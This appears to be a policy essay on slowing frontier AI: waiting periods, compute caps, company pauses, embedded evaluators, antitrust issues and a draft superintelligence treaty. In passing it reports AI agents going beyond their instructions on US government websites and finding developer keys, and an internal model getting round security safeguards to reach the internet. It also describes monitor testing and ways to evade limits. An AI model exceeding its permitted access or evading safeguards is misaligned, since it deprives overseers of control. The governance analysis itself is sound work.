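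Carlsmith's main objection to a halt is that it would be hard to maintain for long enough. Enhancing human brains and then waiting for the enhanced people to do their research would probably take more than a decade, and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a leader who has stopped in about 27 months (3.3 halvings). With a hundredth of the compute, it would take nearly four and a half years (6.6 halvings). Algorithms might improve more slowly during a halt, since fewer people would have the chips to test new ideas, or faster if AI did the research.

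The dispute therefore depends on whether alignment research can advance step by step with models that are not yet dangerous. If so, a delay of a few years is valuable and a halt of decades may be unnecessary. Otherwise, a few years gain little, and Carlsmith's arithmetic is more a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares than a reason to reject their diagnosis.

### How much delay a measure buys

AI companies build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing tasks well, and models learn to write code and solve science problems at this stage, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Progress also depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. To slow AI, a measure must reduce one of these inputs or make developers use it less efficiently, as Larsen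 and Dean (2026) put it in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. If a measure restricts only one input, developers can make up much of the difference with the others.

In December 2026, Lifland estimated the effect of Anthropic putting off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer.

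Postponing a training run by six weeks sets a company back by less than six weeks, mainly because the rest of its research continues. Suppose the new model would have let researchers work 6% faster than they do with the present one. In six weeks without it, they would lose 6% of 42 days' work, or about two and a half days. Even if the new model made them 50% faster, they would fall only about two weeks behind. The postponed run can also use any better methods they find in the meantime.

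Pretraining may not be the bottleneck in AI development. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough that further training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then build better AI systems.

Other measures would gain more time. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's latest model. Larsen and Dean instead propose a 15% cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. Their example company starts at 64%.

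| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Postpone one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for a superhuman AI researcher, about 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| The same 14-day wait | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
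| Wait 60–90 days | About 2 months for a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5–5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| Wait 60 days | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Cap capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period for every new model can delay superintelligence by more than the length of the period, because each generation of AI helps build the next and the delays add up. The effect is small at first, when a two-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest, and grows as progress speeds up. A compute cap works immediately, so elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine the two if politics allowed.

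These estimates all come from one group of forecasters or its model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The same forecasters did not foresee the speed-up of 2026. Their ranking of the measures is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because it follows from how much of the research process each measure affects. Apart from the compute cap, no measure in the table would gain close to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

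### Catching up afterwards

A common objection is that progress would jump as soon as a limit ended. If companies could not train larger models for a year but kept improving their algorithms at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the same chips would do about 2.8 times as much by the end of the year. Researchers call this unused potential an overhang, and its form depends on the limit. Larsen and colleagues note that a ban on training builds up unused algorithms, a cap on research builds up compute that companies could switch back to research, and a waiting period builds up capable models that nobody is allowed to use for research yet. Thieves could also steal the unused algorithms and give them to someone who ignores the limit.

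Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress later does more damage than the extra time does good. They add that a limit might last, or that governments might lift it gradually. The reply is sound but incomplete, because Amodei's gold-mine argument makes the objection more serious than the number of months alone suggests. If researchers learn most from the most capable models, a year's delay followed by a jump gives them more time with today's models and less with the more informative ones that follow. Limits that also cover algorithms, or that end in small steps, keep more of the benefit of slowing down.

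### The benefits forgone

Delay also postpones whatever good advanced AI would do. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive today and concluded that even an ideal slowdown should last a few years at most.

Suppose safe superintelligence would end ordinary death, but building it today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. A year's delay therefore lowers the average person's chance of reaching the good outcome by 0.75% of 80%, or 0.6 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile if a year of safety research reduces the 20% risk by more than that. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, which gives a yearly death rate of 2.5% and raises the threshold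 to 2 points. How fast the risk falls matters most, since even a 99% risk would give no reason to wait if it never fell.

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's death rate is too high, and also objects to leaving out future generations. For civilisation as a whole, the danger of waiting is that some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys it first. Carlsmith puts this risk at roughly 0.1% a year, so even slow safety progress would justify a delay. The risk would be higher if AI short of superintelligence made biological weapons easier to build. The same reasoning counts against holding AI back for decades over a very small risk. Delay can lower a 1% risk by at most one percentage point, which, at the death rate of 0.75% a year, would justify a wait of little more than a year for people alive today.

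### Spending a lead over China

The most politically powerful objection to slowing down is that a careful country would lose its lead to a less careful one. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If the lead is seven months, Chinese companies will need seven months to reach today's American level. The United States could keep two of those months in reserve, in case the estimate is wrong, and use the other five for caution.

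If both countries normally advance at the same pace, American companies could stop for five months, or work at half speed for ten months and do five months' worth of research. Either way, they gain five months for safety.

Parrack argues that the United States can slow down more because its most important advantage is in chips. It has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this could make the American company's research about 1.9 times as fast. If so, the company could work at 53% of full speed for a year, doing research that would otherwise take 6.3 months, and keep its whole lead. If it also gave up five months of its lead that year, it would do only 3.7 months' worth of full-speed research and gain 8.3 months for safety.

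The larger figure may be too high. If American companies did research almost twice as fast, their lead should be growing quickly, yet Amodei still describes it in months. Chinese companies may be making up the difference by copying, for example by training their models on the outputs of American ones. In that case, slower American progress would also slow China, because it would have weaker models to copy and steal. But copying also means that one theft of model weights could wipe out the lead before anyone had used it for safety work.

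Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. However, no single company can use that lead alone. American companies are usually within a few months of each other, so one that stopped for five months would probably lose its place to a domestic competitor, and the country's most advanced AI would arrive almost as soon. The leading American companies would have to slow down together to use the full lead of five to eight months. Even that is less than the year or two Amodei wants, and Lifland, who thinks many years are necessary, concludes that China would probably have to slow down too.

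## Can AI companies slow themselves down?

A company can slow its own work without anyone's permission, and Amodei's three-step plan of September 2026 begins with action by individual companies. First, each frontier AI company would give outside safety assessors, called embedded evaluators, lasting access similar to that of its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government help to overcome legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to embedded evaluators, regardless of what its competitors did.

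In a November essay, Amodei added five principles for American legislation. In *AI*, a commentary on that essay, Parekh (2026) points out that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes risk reports with some parts redacted |
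| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or bodies they license, and a government power to block releases, training and internal use | Lets METR review its risk reports |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for independent assessors | Has begun working with them |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60–90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
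| Pacing the frontier | Capability thresholds that no model may pass without matching gains in safety and security | Has delayed one training run and paused general releases |

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. Companies that obeyed the new rules would still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a similar law, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the White House may respond coldly.

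### How embedded evaluators would work

Outside testers usually get a nearly finished model for a short time. They would have missed most of what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026, because the agents cooperated inside the company's own test environment and the evidence was in its internal records. Embedded evaluators would stay inside the company, and Amodei wants them to check that staff keep its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to help assess the training process as well as the finished model.

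Suppose a company promises that a monitoring program will read everything its agents do. The evaluators could try to get a forbidden action past the monitor, read the alerts that staff dismissed, and check whether the monitor was switched on, since nobody had switched on OpenAI's check in July. They would then report their findings. Under Amodei's proposed law, the government could respond by blocking a release, a training run or internal use of a model, after a defined administrative procedure. Without that law, evaluators can only persuade the company or warn the public, and the company may redact part of the warning, as Anthropic did with METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed.

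Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over its decisions, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. Evaluators could more easily check whether a company had kept a specific promise. That would help any joint slowdown, since a company has little reason to hold back if it can't tell whether its competitors are doing the same.

### How a speed limit would work

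AI companies have used their models for years to filter data and make calculations more efficient, and Amodei does not want to stop that. Amodei worries about "full" recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. The proposed waiting period is meant to keep companies from going that far.

After a company finished training a significantly more capable model, its researchers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. They could keep using the previous model in the meantime. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic's own 14-day version lets staff use the new model for safety and security work from the first day.

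The waits would then limit the speed of a chain in which each model builds the next. Six successive 60-day waits take almost a year, however quickly the models work, while six 14-day waits take twelve weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers six generations an optimistic guess at how many remain, and compares Anthropic to a driver who approaches a precipice in thick fog and slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

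Amodei calls the waiting period "a control rod", in a passage that Gould and Bostock quote, but it is closer to a reactor's delayed neutrons. In a nuclear reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split others, and control rods absorb neutrons so that the reaction stops growing. Fewer than 1% of the neutrons emerge late, often by several seconds, which slows changes in the reaction enough for operators to react. A waiting period similarly lengthens the time between generations of models without stopping growth. Reactor operators also need the rods, and the nearest thing to a rod in Amodei's scheme is the government's power to block a model.

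Companies could also avoid the wait. They could improve their models in small steps, so that none counted as "significantly" more capable than the last. Researchers could use a new model before its training had officially ended, or train an older model on the new model's outputs. They could also label capability research as safety research, sometimes accurately, since the two overlap. An evaluator could catch some of this, but only with access to records of which model did which job.

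### What the companies have done

Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, to improve alignment and better protect its model weights. CEO Dario Amodei stressed that no security incident prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving over 100 more, including several of its most senior capability leads. Parekh notes that Amodei describes all these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

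Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause makes it harder for criminals to exploit the newest models, but it does little about self-improvement, because Anthropic's researchers can still use an unreleased model once the 14 days are over. If the pause lasts, the public will know less about what the most capable models can do.

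OpenAI has paused training twice in three months. The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and the company also shifted resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The second came in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. In one case, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data, though they gathered only public information. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. Lotz gives a different reason for the September pause, an internal model that got round security safeguards to reach the internet.

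These pauses are the best evidence that a leading company will stop valuable work after a scare. But OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and both pauses came after something had gone wrong. With more dangerous models, a pause after the first accident might come too late.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's November essay. They argue for building smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on such limits. Downes (2026), in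 a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, considers the proposal equivalent to having no limits.

Downes is too dismissive of the demand for safeguards, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. Downes's complaint is fairer when applied to evolving limits, which restrain a company only if someone else decides when they change. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with better models scoring lower. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The measure is convenient during pretraining, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at research without lowering its perplexity, so a limit on perplexity alone would miss part of what makes a model dangerous.

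### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the phrase in place of "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

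1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

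Banks organise their own risk management in a similar way, with separate people to run the controls, check them and audit them. Banks also answer to a government supervisor, but the Accord provides for no supervisor. It creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that ignored it would face no penalty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

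Amodei welcomed the Accord as support for measures similar to embedded evaluators. That reading is generous, because an auditor can assess a company's controls with far less access than an employee has. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance. Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an invitation to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police.

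### Can a company judge its own risk?

The Accord leaves each company to decide whether its models are safe enough. In October 2026, METR examined one such judgement in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

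That is a weak basis for reassurance, because it disappears as the models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So Anthropic probably reached the right answer for July, but its methods might not show when that answer stopped being right. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR review its work, and companies that allow no outside reviewers may be judging their risks no better.

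The judgement is harder because the people who decide whether a model is safe work for a company that profits from using and selling it. Even calls for restraint can be self-serving, since a leading company may gain from rules that are harder for smaller competitors to meet. Opponents of restraint can have a financial interest too. Huang, who rejected Amodei's September proposal, sells chips that a slowdown might leave unsold. These interests don't show that anyone is insincere, but they are a good reason to give the final decision to someone with no stake in the outcome.

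Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay. One morning's trading in a volatile stock is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not expect these measures to cost the company much. A year-long pause would better test Anthropic's willingness to put safety before profit.

### Competition and antitrust law

Critics of Amodei's September essay recalled Anthropic's earlier statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else. Amodei's answer is a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. This may well work for practices that companies can copy without giving up much, but slowing down would require a larger sacrifice.

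Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into two races, one to better safety practices and one to superintelligence. If even the best available practices are inadequate, the race to superintelligence does more harm than the better practices do good.

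Many people inside the companies would accept a joint slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a call for the ability to pace AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. But an agreement between the companies could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements that limit output, and a pact to train fewer or weaker models could look like that kind of agreement.

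On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Executives can favour the same policy without an agreement, so the subscribers will need more than similar statements to prove one. Even so, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage real negotiations.

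Safety concerns may not be a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court replied that the Sherman Act does not allow judges to consider whether competition is good or bad.

Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Both positions make sense for different kinds of work. Companies can generally share test methods and accident reports without much legal risk, but they would need protection before agreeing on how much computing power to use or when to train a model. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Congress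 could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing a waiting period, because companies would then be obeying the law and would not need an agreement with each other.

### The precedent of bank supervisors

Amodei cites bank supervision as the precedent for embedded evaluators. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, assign year-round teams of examiners to the largest American banks. The examiners read internal reports, question managers and check whether the bank has valued its loans realistically.

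This works in large part because examiners have legal power behind them. They can demand a bank's records, and their agencies can fine the bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its managers. Banks also depend on the state for their licences and deposit insurance. Banks can show examiners their secrets because the law keeps supervisory information confidential. Examiners also have numerical requirements to enforce, above all the minimum capital a bank must have to absorb losses.

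Bank supervision has still failed badly. Examiners were working inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis, but a 2009 internal study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that they had been too deferential to the people they supervised. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, after depositors withdrew $42 billion in one day. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find.

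Embedded evaluators at AI companies lack most of what made bank supervision work. They have no legal right to enter, no agency behind them that can punish a company, and no accepted equivalent of a capital requirement. Amodei's proposed law would provide the first two. Bank supervision's confidentiality rules would be easy to copy, but the public would then learn less. The problems that caused bank supervision to fail carry over more easily. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see things as the staff do, and a fast takeoff could happen before a slow series of warnings leads to action, as the run on Silicon Valley Bank did.

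Governments can also repair much of the damage when bank supervisors fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the US government guaranteed all of its deposits within days. No government could similarly repair the damage from losing control of a superintelligence. Bank supervision is a good model for giving outsiders access and authority, but AI evaluators would therefore need to fail much less often.

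### The precedent of Asilomar

Biologists paused their own research in the 1970s, soon after they learned to join DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. The group feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. Berg later wrote that the pause was universally observed.

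In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the paused experiments. They agreed that precautions should increase with the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous would have to wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

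The pause succeeded partly because it covered a short list of experiments and had a clear purpose, to work out how to contain the organisms. Most of the scientists worked at public institutions, which Berg thought let them speak freely. He doubted that the same approach would work once many researchers worked for companies with commercial interests. After the pause, the NIH could enforce the rules by withdrawing funding from laboratories that broke them.

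The weaknesses of Asilomar matter for AI too. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the public had little say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban on some of the research at Harvard and MIT. The NIH's rules did not bind private companies, which were just starting to enter the field. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH soon relaxed its rules. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can stop briefly when a danger is uncertain and little money is at stake, but it is poor evidence that they would hold back for years from something dangerous and very profitable.

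Frontier AI helpfully resembles the biology of 1974 in that a small number of organisations do the most advanced work. Anthropic's delay also has a similar purpose to the biologists' pause, since the company wants better security before it trains a more capable model. But AI companies have far more to lose by waiting than the biologists did, and they have not agreed on which work to stop or what would justify resuming it. They also don't depend on a public funder that could enforce such an agreement. Congress could take on the NIH's role and, unlike the NIH, could bind private companies, but its rules would still leave developers in China free to continue.

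## What would a treaty against superintelligence say?

Congress cannot bind developers in China, and a pause by one country would not last long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, therefore drafted a global treaty, published in November 2025 with commentary on each of its fifteen articles. They call its numbers best guesses and admit that governments lack the will to adopt it. But the draft is specific enough for readers to judge where it would work and where it would fail.

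### The ban and who would run it

Article I forbids the parties to develop, deploy or seek superintelligence, and requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft limits countable things such as chips and arithmetic operations. It treats anyone who develops AI beyond those limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence, whatever their stated purpose.

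The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, which could admit other members later. A technical body under the Council would keep the registers, send inspectors and adjust the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. Other countries could attend review conferences and suggest amendments but could not vote.

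Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could act quickly. But it can act only by consensus, even when deciding on surprise inspections of suspected sites. Under the current draft, China or the United States could therefore veto an inspection of a data centre on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft encourages them to use.

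### Limits on training

The draft treaty sorts training runs by how much compute they use. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, whereas its developers can estimate the compute in advance.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer reports all code and data beforehand, uses only techniques on an approved list, and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
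| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at less training compute than frontier models used in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by then 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. People could keep running those models, since many of the weights are public and no government could recall them. The limit on further training, which is lower, is meant to stop anyone from making them much more capable.

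### How long would the largest unregistered cluster need?

Limits on training are useless if people can train in secret, so the draft also covers hardware. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to register every cluster with more computing power than sixteen NVIDIA H100s, a widely used AI chip, and move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

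If an H100 does about 10^15 operations a second and 40% of that goes into useful work, sixteen of them do 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. At that rate, someone cheating with one unregistered cluster would need about 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to do 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues get two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed.

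The limit on further training gives much less protection. The same sixteen chips would reach 10^23 operations in six months under the first set of assumptions and in about ten weeks under the second. This matters because Larsen, Lifland and Westover think further training might be enough to turn an existing model into a superhuman AI researcher. The draft also caps an unregistered cluster's memory at 1,280 gigabytes, which would make it hard to retrain the largest models.

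A cheat could also use several small clusters. Ten of them, with perhaps $5 million worth of chips, could reach 10^24 operations in six months if they worked together without losing efficiency. The draft treats chips that share a workload as a single cluster wherever they are, so this would break the treaty, but inspectors would have trouble noticing it. In April 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, to which Scher and colleagues belong, examined whether such covert training could undermine international limits.

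### Why better algorithms erode a fixed threshold

A compute threshold is a stand-in for capability, but the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Ho and colleagues estimated a rate of progress that Scher and colleagues put at a threefold saving in compute each year. At that rate, a training run just inside the 10^24 limit would, after two years, produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 at the start. The table shows how this would change the five-year calculation.

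| Years of progress | Compute for a model that first took 10^24 FLOP | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 6–7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 2 months |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3 weeks |

A cheat would finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms before starting to train. Waiting about eighteen months and then training for eleven months would take under two and a half years in total, half the time needed by someone who began on the first day.

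The technical body could lower the limits to keep up, but not indefinitely. After three years at this rate, the limit of sixteen chips would have to fall to less than one, and inspectors would have to look for single machines in offices and homes. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven when it appeared, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The technical body might get no warning of another such invention. The average rate of progress is uncertain too. In December 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to match an existing capability might fall by a factor of 60 a year. At that rate, a capability that takes sixteen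 chips five years to reach today would take them a month next year.

### The ban on research

For this reason the draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions cover research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over scattered chips, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make them. The technical body would class each kind of restricted research as controlled, meaning researchers could continue under supervision, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

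Restricting research is the most intrusive part of the treaty, and the rest depends on it. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They think these could be enforced because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a new approach to machine intelligence might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

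In the United States, the ban might also violate freedom of speech, a question the courts have never settled. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about building nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thought of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how the hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether the law was constitutional. The ban would affect many more people than that law did, because thousands of academics and companies publish AI methods, while few people outside government ever worked on bomb design.

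Officials would also have to deal with the overlap between safety and capability research. Strict enforcement would delay the alignment research that the treaty is supposed to allow time for, but leniency would make the ban largely ineffective.

### What stays allowed

The treaty would block the next generation of general-purpose models, but most people who use AI would notice little at first. They could still use today's chatbots, and companies could keep running existing models and buying new chips for monitored facilities. Developers could still build AI for particular purposes such as diagnosing disease, discovering drugs or driving cars, and the technical body could let them exceed 10^24 FLOP for something it considered safe.

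Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead. A country that broke the treaty might then need a decade or more to rebuild its AI industry, which would give others time to stop it. They decided chips were too useful to give up, and accepted a much shorter breakout time. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, at the same 40% utilisation, would pass the 10^24 limit in about seven hours. Building superintelligence would presumably take far more computing than that, but a superpower that left the treaty openly could start immediately.

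These permissions rest partly on a judgment Scher and colleagues made in August 2025, that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on training and largely ignore how people used finished models. That judgment now looks outdated, because METR's October 2026 assessment suggests that AI now causes most of the remaining speed-up in Anthropic's progress. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do a large part of AI research, a treaty would also have to control how people used it, which would require more invasive checks. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need such controls from the start.

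### States that stay out

Members would not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a country that refused to join. That country might still rent computing power in member countries, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Scher and colleagues expect that these terms, together with pressure from the United States and China, would lead nearly every country to join.

If a holdout tried to build superintelligence, the draft would have members first impose sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council. If those measures failed or there was no time for them, Article XII would let members sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Members would have to explain each attack publicly and stop once the danger was over, and they would promise not to retaliate against one another for such attacks.

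The draft is unusually explicit about the use of force, because Scher and colleagues think a threat deters better when everyone understands it. The legal basis is doubtful. They appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack that has occurred, and many lawyers reject its use against a danger that is still developing. The promise not to retaliate would bind only members, so a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty could respond to a strike on its data centres as it would to any other attack.

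The draft lets a member withdraw only if it decides that the treaty endangers its supreme interests. The member must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its registered clusters and its chip-making equipment. A small country might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so when it believed its supreme interests were at stake.

### How would it end?

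The draft treaty has no expiry date. Its commentary suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions, including an alignment field with many years of success and an international AI project under global monitoring, but the articles contain no test for ending the treaty. Finke (2026), in the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers this a gap that could keep countries from signing. None of the earlier arms-control and environmental agreements that Finke examined defines when its purpose has been achieved, and they mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member may leave.

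Finke compares possible conditions for raising or abolishing a compute limit by four standards. Finke ranks accuracy highest, followed by respect for sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent in earlier treaties. A condition is accurate if countries can meet it only when the danger has really fallen.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed term runs out | Low | High | Medium | High |
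| A country withdraws because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Society and safety research are better prepared | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Existing AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |

A treaty with a fixed term is easy to understand, but it would expire whether or not AI had become safer. Companies that expected the treaty to lapse could also spend its last year getting ready to race.

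A test based on expert consensus would measure more directly whether the treaty is still needed. A council of AI safety researchers might, for example, estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty, and advise ending it once it no longer made a substantial difference to that chance. But governments may weigh unemployment or military risk differently from the experts, and might refuse to sign if a council could overrule them.

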